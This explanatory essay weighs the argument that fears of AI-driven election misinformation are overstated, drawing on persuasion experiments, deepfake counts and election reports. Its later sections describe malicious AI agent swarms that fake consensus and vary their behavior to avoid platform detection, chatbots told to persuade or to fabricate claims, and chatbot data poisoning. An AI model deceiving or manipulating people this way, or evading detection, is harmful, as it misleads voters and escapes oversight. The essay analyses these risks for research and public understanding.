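# The case that fears of AI mass manipulation and misinformation are overstated

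## Why do skeptics say that more and better fakes will not mislead many more people?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians, journalists and many AI researchers have warned that such systems will fill public debate with convincing falsehoods and let campaigns or hostile governments manipulate voters cheaply. A smaller group of communication scholars and cognitive scientists thinks these warnings are overstated. Their case rests mostly on older research into how people find, ignore and judge information, and very little of it depends on AI performing poorly.

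Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that uses AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. A cheap fake misleads without AI, such as a cropped picture, a slowed video or a real photograph with a false caption. Manipulation is the loosest of these terms. Writers use it for influence they consider illegitimate because it deceives, works covertly or exploits a weakness, and they disagree about where it begins.

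Worry about AI and misinformation is widespread. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, note that leaders in politics, business and the media named both misinformation and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as potentially severe near-term risks in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Reports of 2024 and 2025. They also cite an eight-country survey in which 84 percent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. When a large survey put similar questions to AI researchers, 86 percent expressed significant or extreme concern that AI would help false information spread, and 79 percent were as worried that someone would use it to manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

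The standard statement of the skeptical case is *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a short commentary that responds to fears that AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier call these fears speculative and say that existing research points to modest effects at best, though they do not claim that AI will have no effect.

### Quantity: who is short of misinformation?

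A larger supply of misinformation leads people to consume more of it only if they want more than they can now find, or if producers have so far struggled to make enough. Simon, Altay and Mercier think neither is true. Misinformation is already abundant, costs almost nothing to make and is rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, very active minority consumes most of it. Low trust in institutions or strong partisanship sets this minority apart, since everyone else could visit the same pages but mostly does not. Similarly, conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find in every country but are more popular where corruption is worse.

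People's limited attention is a second limit, because a false story has no effect until someone sees it, and more stories do not give people more time to see them. People also spend most of that time on other things. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023), in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, point out that the internet consists mainly of memes and entertainment, with news and misinformation both a minor part.

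This part of the argument is the best supported, because it draws on records of what people read. Most of those records predate ChatGPT, so they show how people behaved when misinformation was cheap to produce but not nearly free. Simon and Altay also accept that AI-made content could have a stronger impact in a "data void", a topic or place about which little information circulates, though they doubt it would outperform authentic material even there.

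### Quality: crude fakes already do the job

Photoshop has let people make convincing false images for decades, yet most people who spread falsehoods still don't bother. They reuse an old photograph, slow down a clip or assert something untrue. Skeptics infer that a lack of realism never limited misinformation. A fake has to support a story that its audience already wants to hear, and a crude one can do that. Polish may even make a fake less effective, since a video that looks too good can seem staged and more plausible claims are often duller.

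Skeptics argue that the source of a video matters more than its quality. Simon and Altay give the example of a poor-quality smartphone video shared by the BBC, which will have far more impact than a sharp video from an ordinary social media account because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Using AI to improve footage hardly improves the reputation of whoever posts it.

AI can, however, fake the source as well as the content, and fabricated news outlets already exist. Simon and Altay also grant that the economics have changed. If a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make, propagandists have less reason to settle for cheap fakes. Simon and Altay regard it as an open empirical question whether switching to deepfakes would make propaganda more persuasive or only more polished.

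### Personalization: the message still has to arrive

Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. Campaigns have long been able to do this for broad groups, but writing a separate message for every voter cost too much. Generative AI removes the writing cost, but campaigns must still pay a platform to show voters the message, which competes with everything else on the screen. Simon, Altay and Mercier treat reaching voters as the real bottleneck.

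Tailoring messages to the reader has also done little to make them more persuasive in experiments. Simon and Altay cite work by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages written by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, persuaded people, but tailored messages had no statistically detectable advantage over generic ones. Tappin and colleagues found diminishing returns when a campaign targeted people by more than a few attributes. Studies that report large benefits tend to ask participants how persuasive a message seems, and people give high ratings to messages they already agree with. The effects are smaller when researchers instead measure attitudes after the message.

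Campaigns also face practical obstacles. Voter data are incomplete and go out of date, and many countries restrict their use by law. Voters dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information. Campaigns also leave many of the available tools unused. Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the US Democrats, reported after the 2024 election that most campaign teams had used AI only for chores such as drafting emails. This limited use reflects habit and lack of know-how, which can change in one election cycle. The experimental results are stronger evidence, but the experiments tested single written messages, not chatbots that argue back.

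### The claim of 20 to 100 times

Generative AI can help honest journalists as well as liars. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier say that because people see so much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

Skeptics base this on a simulation in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022). In it, 1,000 people come across news items, 5 percent of which are misinformation. They accept 60 percent of the reliable items and 30 percent of the misleading ones, rates taken from experiments. The overall score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of misleading items accepted, as a share of all items.

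Suppose people see 1,000 news items, of which 950 are reliable and 50 are misleading. If acceptance of the reliable items rises by one percentage point, people accept 9.5 more of them. To offset that gain, they would have to accept 9.5 more misleading items, a rise of 19 points. In general, if *p* is the misleading share, acceptance of misleading news must rise by (1 − *p*)/*p* points to offset each one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news.

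| Misleading items per 1,000 seen | Extra reliable items accepted after a one-point rise | Rise in acceptance of misleading items that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 99 points |
| 50 | 9.5 | 19 points |
| 100 | 9.0 | 9 points |
| 200 | 8.0 | 4 points |

The figures in "20 to 100" are rounded from 19 and 99, which correspond to misleading shares of 5 and 1 percent. At 1 percent, the offsetting rise of 99 points is impossible if people already accept 30 percent of misleading items, because acceptance can then rise by only 70 points.

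The shares of 1 and 5 percent fairly represent the estimates Acerbi and colleagues collected of misinformation as a part of people's online news, which were between 0.7 and 6 percent in the United States, 4 to 5 percent in France, about 1 percent in Germany and 0.1 percent in the United Kingdom. But most of the studies classify news by its source, counting everything from an outlet with a bad record as misinformation and nothing from a respectable one. They also leave out individuals' own posts, group chats and memes, where an AI-made image or voice clip is likely to spread. Nobody knows what share those channels would add. If they brought the total to 20 percent, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the multiplier would fall to 4.

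The simulation's main result is also slightly overstated, though not by enough to matter much. Acerbi and colleagues report that ending all acceptance of misinformation would improve the score about as much as a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news. On their own baseline settings, it should take a rise of about 1.6 points, since ending acceptance of misinformation removes 15 accepted falsehoods per 1,000 items and each one-point rise adds 9.5 accepted reliable items.

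A more serious problem is that the score weights every item equally. Nine accurate weather reports do not help a voter who believes a false claim about the date of the election. If misleading items make up 5 percent of the total and the average one does 19 times as much harm as the average reliable item does good, a one-point rise in acceptance of misleading items cancels the gain from a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable ones. Acerbi and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two answers. Any falsehood could be met by a correction that does as much good as the falsehood does harm, and much misinformation that looks dangerous seems to have had minimal effects. The first answer works only if the correction reaches the people who saw the falsehood. The second is an empirical claim about typical items, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out the rare item that does extraordinary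 damage.

The simulation also gives everyone the same mix of news, though the simulated people differ in how much they see. In reality, misleading news makes up a much larger share of what some people see, and for someone whose news is half misleading, the multiplier is one. Skeptics can reply that such people sought out this material and mostly believe it already, so better fakes would persuade few more of them. That is a reasonable answer for election results, but a weaker one for harms that need only a few believers, such as threats against election officials.

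Finally, the ratio compares two gains, so it supports the skeptics only if AI also makes people more likely to accept reliable news. By 2025 Simon and Altay had partly changed their position on this. They assume that cheap, high-quality output benefits misinformation producers proportionally more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect. If reliable news gains nothing, any improvement in fakes is a net loss, though with 50 misleading items in 1,000, a ten-point rise in acceptance still means only five more falsehoods believed. The calculation is good evidence that better fakes won't make the average news diet much more misleading, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a single well-timed fake.

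### From three fears to six

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, published in July 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, applies the argument to elections. Simon and Altay cover the three older fears and add three more: that voters will get bad information from chatbots, that people will stop believing anything, and that they will form relationships with AI systems that then sway them.

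Simon and Altay cite evidence that chatbots have a poor record as a source of information. In February 2024, Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton put questions about the US election to five AI models and found the answers often inaccurate or misleading. But Simon and Altay argue that friends and relatives also get things wrong with great confidence, and people cope. They take more seriously the possibility that chatbots will displace better sources or weaken news organizations financially, though they say no one has yet demonstrated this.

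The fear of general disbelief includes the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Both papers acknowledge this tactic and cite experiments by Schiff and colleagues in which it helped politicians somewhat. But the skeptics doubt that AI adds much. Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, and whether such a denial succeeds depends largely on whether the audience trusts the person making it. Simon and Altay also report a small German experiment in which seeing a deepfake made participants rate all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the clip was fake. Participants saw one short clip and the researchers did not test them again later, so the drop may have been momentary. The skeptics therefore claim only that no one has shown a large effect on general disbelief,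 not that the effect is small.

The skeptics' argument has changed most on relationships with AI. In 2023, a footnote dismissed as entirely speculative the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation. Two years later, skeptics gave the idea its own section, where their main reply is an analogy with marriage. Long-term partners are about as close as people get, yet research finds little evidence that they persuade each other to adopt new political views; mostly they chose someone who already agreed with them. Skeptics therefore doubt that a chatbot would do better. The comparison is clever but not decisive, because few spouses set out to change a vote, whereas a chatbot could be designed to do so, have the same conversation with millions of people, and be revised if its approach fails.

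Both papers acknowledge their limits. The evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and the 2023 paper could not rule out larger harm elsewhere. It also credits the low level of misinformation in those countries to journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, so the finding depends partly on institutions that can decay. The 2025 paper adds that current evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but not subtle ones.

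### AI accounts that simulate agreement

In the reach argument, misinformation is a series of items that compete for attention. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe a threat that does not fit this description in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

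Such agents would join existing communities and take part for months. They would post the same idea in many unconnected places and like one another's posts, until ordinary members concluded that most people agreed. Schroeder calls this synthetic consensus and, in an interview quoted in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026), describes it as "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale".

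If this works, it gets around several of the defenses skeptics point to. The operator doesn't have to buy advertising. No single post has to persuade anybody, because the number of apparently separate voices is what persuades people, so quantity matters. The messages seem to come from people's own peers, whom they trust. Even open vigilance, Mercier's name for the mental mechanisms by which people check a claim and accept it when they have good reason, protects people less than usual, because agreement among independent people is normally a good reason to believe something.

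*Don't Panic (Yet)* came out six months before the article in *Science*, so a reply has to be inferred from what Simon and Altay say about related problems. Most people get their political news from a few familiar outlets, which limits how much a crowd of strangers can influence them. Repetition makes a claim more believable in the laboratory, but the effect disappears when people distrust the source. Platforms also often detect large influence operations and expose them. This last point is the weakest here, because detection relies on finding accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and a swarm would vary its behavior to avoid detection.

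Skeptics can also cite evidence from their opponents, Schroeder and colleagues, who note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labor, including its cost, its pace, and how quickly staff could try something new. But cheaper writing alone would not have changed who saw the accounts, though successfully infiltrating new communities might. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI agents can do this outside a simulation, and so far neither has field evidence. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for Africa, finds no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running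 influence operations at scale. However, a good swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it is for deepfakes.

### Chatbots that already have an audience

Reaching people is also no longer an obstacle when they come of their own accord, as they do when they ask a chatbot about the news. For the 2026 edition of its annual Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Ten percent had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Among people under 35, it was about one in six, according to the investigative journalism network GIJN.

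Both sides can cite those numbers, because a tenth of respondents is a mass audience but well short of the 24 percent who get news from YouTube. Press Gazette, a trade publication, also notes that chatbot use for news did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. The figures for politics in particular are older. A 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite found that 7 percent of respondents used generative AI for political news and information, and 27 percent trusted it for that purpose.

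Low trust among the general public offers some protection, but chatbot users are the relevant group, and they are less wary. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44 percent of users trust AI-generated news, and only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources. The low click-through rate is a problem for the skeptics' argument, because they had cited links as one way for users to check an answer.

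Simon and Altay doubt that outsiders could seize control of a major chatbot, or that its owner would sell campaigns access to users' conversations. But they cannot rule out that a company would slant its chatbot's answers to please a government or for its own political reasons. They expect regulation and a public backlash to make this somewhat harder, and think that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered. Their points about scarce attention and the price of advertising do not apply to such a case, because the chatbot already has an audience. The skeptics have to rely on the argument that this audience is hard to persuade.

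## Are people as hard to persuade as the skeptics claim?

The idea that people are hard to persuade comes mainly from Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers.

His argument starts from a 2010 paper on "epistemic vigilance" that he wrote with Dan Sperber and colleagues. Speakers often gain by misleading listeners. If believing other people had harmed listeners on average, natural selection would have favored those who ignored speech, and speakers would have had no reason to talk. People still talk and listen, so Sperber and colleagues conclude that humans evolved ways to filter out enough bad information to keep listening worthwhile.

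Listeners check a message against what they already believe, and if the two conflict, they want a good argument before they change their minds. They also consider whether the speaker is competent, what she stands to gain and whether she has been right before.

Mercier thinks people become stubborn when they are exhausted or under pressure. Psychologists have often assumed instead that people believe what they hear by default and need mental effort to doubt it, which would make tired or distracted people gullible. On Mercier's account, the oldest check is to reject whatever conflicts with existing beliefs, and the ability to weigh arguments and expertise came later, which allowed people to accept more. Someone too exhausted or pressured to use the later abilities falls back on the older check. One of his examples is the Korean War, when Chinese captors subjected American prisoners to hardship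 and constant indoctrination, yet only about two dozen refused to go home afterwards.

Many people profess absurd beliefs, but Mercier argues that these beliefs often hardly affect what they do. In 2016 a rumor spread that associates of Hillary Clinton were running a child abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. One believer went there with a rifle. Most of the others did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review, which isn't how people behave when they think children are in danger nearby. Mercier thinks people often repeat such stories to show loyalty or to justify hostility they already felt.

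That defense only partly applies to elections. A belief might still affect how people vote even if it is too shallow to make them take a risk, because voting on it carries no personal risk.

### Deception that works anyway

In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a reviewer with an interest in anthropology agrees that people aren't gullible but thinks Mercier underestimates how often deception succeeds. Some of the best examples come from Mercier's own book. As a student, he gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor with a lost wallet. Around 1850, a swindler named Samuel Thompson approached people in New York and Philadelphia as if he knew them, asked whether they trusted him with their watches, and walked off with them. Mercier explains that once people accept that someone is who he says he is, his requests make sense, and that calling a person a fraud to his face is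 awkward. The reviewer replies that every society has conventions like these and people willing to exploit them.

The reviewer also points out that if people reject claims that conflict with their views, they may too easily believe claims that support those views. The failure of mass propaganda is weak evidence of how well people deceive each other in person, because humans did not evolve with mass media.

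These anecdotes don't show how often deception works. But the difference between broadcasting and conversation matters here, because most of the skeptics' evidence concerns short campaign messages, and a chatbot can hold a conversation with everyone.

### Campaigns and advertising

Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads during the 2024 US presidential election, according to Simon and Altay. If people were easy to persuade, spending on that scale should change a lot of votes.

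Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments that compared voters contacted by a real campaign with similar voters the campaign left alone. The average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers door to door. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

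Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about and rely mostly on party labels to decide the rest. Campaign contact many months before an election often changed people's minds, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

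An average effect of zero can also hide persuadable groups. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how Working America ran early experiments to find such groups and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. The method required a large organization with money for experiments, and it worked only in some elections.

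One objection is that propaganda works by repetition, so a trial of one leaflet or one visit will miss most of its effect. The best test is an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) with 2 million persuadable US voters, of whom about 1.7 million received eight months of political advertising on social media. Simon and Altay report that the ads changed turnout slightly more on one side than the other, an effect "much smaller than pundits and media commentators often assume". In a second experiment, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on their knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinion of the candidates.

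This is good evidence that small advertising effects don't add up to large ones over a single campaign. However, the eight-month trial's finding concerns who voted, and the ads came from an obvious partisan source. Neither experiment rules out that people absorb a falsehood over several years from friends or a favorite broadcaster.

### Telling true news from false

People's ability to spot falsehoods is a separate question from whether a campaign can change their vote. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had debunked. On average, participants rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. True news received the higher rating in 298 of the 303 estimates.

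Pfänder and Altay also compared how far people's ratings of true and false news fell short of perfect accuracy. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations larger for true news, so participants erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. This fits Mercier's view that resistance is the default.

But this excess skepticism disappeared when the news suited the participants' own politics, though they were just as good at telling true from false. This partly supports the reviewer's point about claims that fit people's views. The experiments also made the task easier than it is in real life, because participants knew they had to judge accuracy and saw falsehoods that someone had already managed to debunk. Only 6 percent of participants were in Asia and 2 percent in Africa.

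The skeptics attribute the common belief that people are easy to fool to the third-person effect, a finding from the 1980s that people consider others much more susceptible than themselves to propaganda and other harmful media. Someone who feels immune to deepfakes can still worry about their effect on everyone else. Simon and Altay suggest that this may be why fears about AI and elections are so widespread.

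The effect is well documented, but it doesn't show that the fears are wrong. If most people think they are less susceptible than average, they may be overestimating everyone else's gullibility or underestimating their own.

### Chatbots that argue back

In December 2025 *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on persuasion by chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Science* paper, reports on 76,977 British adults who each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would achieve an estimated 15.9 points,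 or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

For the *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and paired them with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Their preferences moved by "a couple of percentage points" on a scale of 0 to 100, Scientific American reports. Other results were larger. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a summary of both papers, reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters "in many cases". These figures measure changes in how strongly people favor a candidate, so a two-point shift doesn't mean that 2 percent of them would change their vote. The small US effect is roughly what one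 would expect from Kalla and Broockman's account shortly before an election between two famous candidates.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The experts competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. Each participant had a text conversation about a British policy without being told whether the other party was human.

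| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

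The AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums were tiny and the charity is popular, so this is weak evidence about costly decisions, but the AI did affect people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

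When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 that people usually update their beliefs only slightly and that lasting changes are rare. The immediate effects are much larger than that implies, but the follow-up results are closer to what they expected.

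### Good arguments, or just a lot of them?

Mercier's theory predicts that people will change their minds when they hear good arguments, and in some respects the chatbots persuaded people in just the way he would expect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to use the sympathetic listening that canvassers practice, worked worse than just telling it to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The models' claims were 81 percent accurate, so people were mostly responding to true information.

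In the 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

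The listeners showed little sign of checking whether the claims were true, which is a problem for Mercier. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners who heard more false claims also felt they had learned more, as did those who heard more true ones.

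This seems to contradict Pfänder and Altay's finding that people are good at telling true news from false. The likely explanation is that people can check a headline against what they know about the world, but they can't do that with an unfamiliar statistic about, say, housing policy, and they don't have time to look up 37 of them. The AI's advantage was indeed somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue. Participants also couldn't judge the claims by their source, since they didn't know who was talking to them and had no track record to go on.

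When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both December papers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But models that produced more claims tended to make more mistakes, and in the most persuasive conditions almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. A chatbot can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out facts that hurt its case.

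The experiments expose a gap in open vigilance without refuting it. People respond to reasons, as Mercier says, but a large number of plausible reasons can persuade them even if many are wrong. His optimism that people resist mass persuasion holds up better when persuaders lack the resources to argue with each person at length. A skeptic can fairly answer that the participants heard only one side. In a real campaign the other party would have its own chatbots, and Kalla and Broockman attribute their null results partly to voters hearing competing arguments.

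### Who would talk to a campaign's chatbot?

All of these experiments involve forced exposure, meaning that researchers paid people to focus on a message they might otherwise have ignored. Outside a study, a campaign has to find people willing to spend several minutes discussing politics with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call this a critical bottleneck.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it would cost to persuade people with chatbots. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign ad. In the first experiment, about five points of the chatbot's effect on support for an immigration policy remained after five weeks. They then advertised conversations with a chatbot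 on Meta's platforms, where $199.74 bought 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 including the cost of running the model, or $74 per person persuaded if one conversation in 20 changes someone's mind. Paying people to take part reduced the cost per person persuaded to between $48 and $53. They estimated that video ads on YouTube would cost $100 per person persuaded.

The chatbots look cheaper than the ads only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbots would keep all of their effect in the real world, while the ads would keep only 1 percent of the effect they had in a survey. That 1 percent was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14 percent. With the median estimate, the ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much.

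Chen and colleagues also conclude that chatbots are harder to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even so, they calculate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000 people, more than the 21,000 they expect from a month of YouTube ads. They warn that 57,000 may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign. In both estimates, they also count a change of opinion on one policy as a vote.

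Newer chatbots would probably do better in such a test. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to build rapport and listen, an approach that did poorly in the larger experiments, and it typically wrote fewer words in a whole conversation than the 2026 models wrote in a single reply. But the effect fades. If only 1.9 points remained, as in the 2026 study five to ten months after the conversations, even the cheapest of Chen and colleagues' conversations would cost about $126 per person persuaded. A campaign could avoid most of that loss by waiting until just before the vote, but Kalla and Broockman found that voters are hardest to persuade then.

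## Has AI-generated content changed an election?

Campaigns, foreign governments and private citizens have used generative AI on voters who, unlike participants in persuasion experiments, were free to ignore it. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the UK's Alan Turing Institute, has tracked the effects in a series of reports since May 2024. It has not found an election that AI decided, but it has called for new safeguards throughout the series.

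### The CETaS reports

In the first report, published before the UK general election of July 2024, CETaS identified AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. It found no clear evidence that results had differed significantly from the polls, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The rate of interference among completed elections was probably higher, because the 112 included some that were still "forthcoming in 2024" (Think Digital Partners, *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, 2024).

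For its September 2024 report, CETaS confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that summer's UK election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Carter in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), CETaS researchers write that most of the viral UK fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. Conventional bot accounts, which posted thousands of comments to make a position look popular, played a larger part. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories about Ukraine, but it often left the prompts in the published articles, which attracted little engagement.

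CETaS's third report described the volume of viral AI disinformation in the US presidential election that November as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", as quoted in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Cases included smears of candidates, fabricated celebrity endorsements and fake American news outlets. Bots linked to China also ran polls on campaign issues to collect demographic information about voters, which could help target later campaigns. Even so, Stockwell reports in *Lessons Learned* (2025) that he and his colleagues found no measurable effect on the result.

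Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, gave a parliamentary committee two reasons why AI content had limited impact on elections in 2024. Voters saw little misleading AI content compared with other misinformation, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. People who saw deepfakes also often agreed with their message already, so the fakes hardened existing divisions but didn't win over undecided voters.

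Some of the evidence for this comes from a data analysis that CETaS commissioned of three prominent US deepfakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent people with right-leaning views, and the video peaked after Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump, reposted it. But the analysis doesn't show who watched the video, and an account as large as Musk's also reaches people who disagree with him or haven't made up their minds.

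CETaS did find other harms. People targeted by fakes received more online abuse, and voters were unsure whether genuine election material was real. Several female politicians said deepfake pornography of them had distressed them, and Stockwell warns that such attacks could discourage women from standing. He also expects more risk in local elections, where voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

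By November 2025 the emphasis had shifted, and *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) focuses mainly on financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk. Stockwell adds that some political parties have made matters worse, as have attackers who "poison" chatbots by planting false material in the data the chatbots draw on. A scam or a false report that a candidate has withdrawn can work without changing anyone's political opinions, so evidence that voters are hard to persuade offers less reassurance about these threats.

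### What the counts include and miss

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. The most common use in this group was for campaigning, usually to improve a candidate's materials. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and in Indonesia cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses.

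Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars for each of the 39 deceptive cases. That is a trivial sum for a campaign or a government, but CETaS found that most viral fakes in the UK came from members of the public, and few people would spend that much on a prank. AI may therefore have considerably expanded what amateurs can do, with little effect on professional propaganda.

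Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, an educational organization, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. That figure leaves out AI content that fact-checkers didn't rate or didn't recognize as AI, and it is a share of items rather than views.

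A party can also reach a large audience with a simple, misleading edit. Before a Scottish by-election in 2025, Reform UK spent an estimated £20,000 to £25,000 on Facebook ads with a selectively edited video of the Scottish Labour leader, Anas Sarwar. Text on the video falsely claimed that he had promised to "prioritise the Pakistani community". According to the Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026), the ads got more than a million impressions.

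Other researchers think the records are too thin to support a conclusion in either direction. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes a New York University team's attempt to build a comprehensive archive of AI in US political communication, which found only 71 examples. Political consultants submitted very few. Meta and Google label some AI-made ads, but the label doesn't appear in the data researchers can download, so the team had to check ads one at a time for a small gray line of text. Brennen and colleagues think declaring that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", a phrase from Kapoor and Narayanan's title, is as premature as predicting disaster was.

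The totals probably leave out some AI fakes. CETaS relied on published reports and counted viral cases, so it would probably have missed a fake that stayed in private group chats or that nobody identified. Missed cases matter less to the comparison with cheap fakes. Even if the News Literacy Project had missed two out of every three AI fakes and no cheap fakes, cheap fakes would still have been more than twice as common.

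The low volume of AI-generated election content in 2024 may not last. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports on a poll of more than 2,000 UK voters before the local elections of May 2026. In it, 30 percent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician. The question covered obvious jokes as well as deception, and respondents can't always tell what is AI-generated. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that such content rarely reaches voters.

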